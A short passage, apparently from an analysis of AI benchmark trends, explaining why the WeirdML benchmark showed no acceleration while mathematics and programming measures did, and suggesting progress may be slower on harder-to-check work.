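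WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted it best. Its tasks give a model only five attempts to write working code and no outside tools, and developers may not have trained for those conditions. The index also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a break in the trend would be hard to detect. The three measures that accelerated mostly cover mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers and developers can train models on the results. Progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check.
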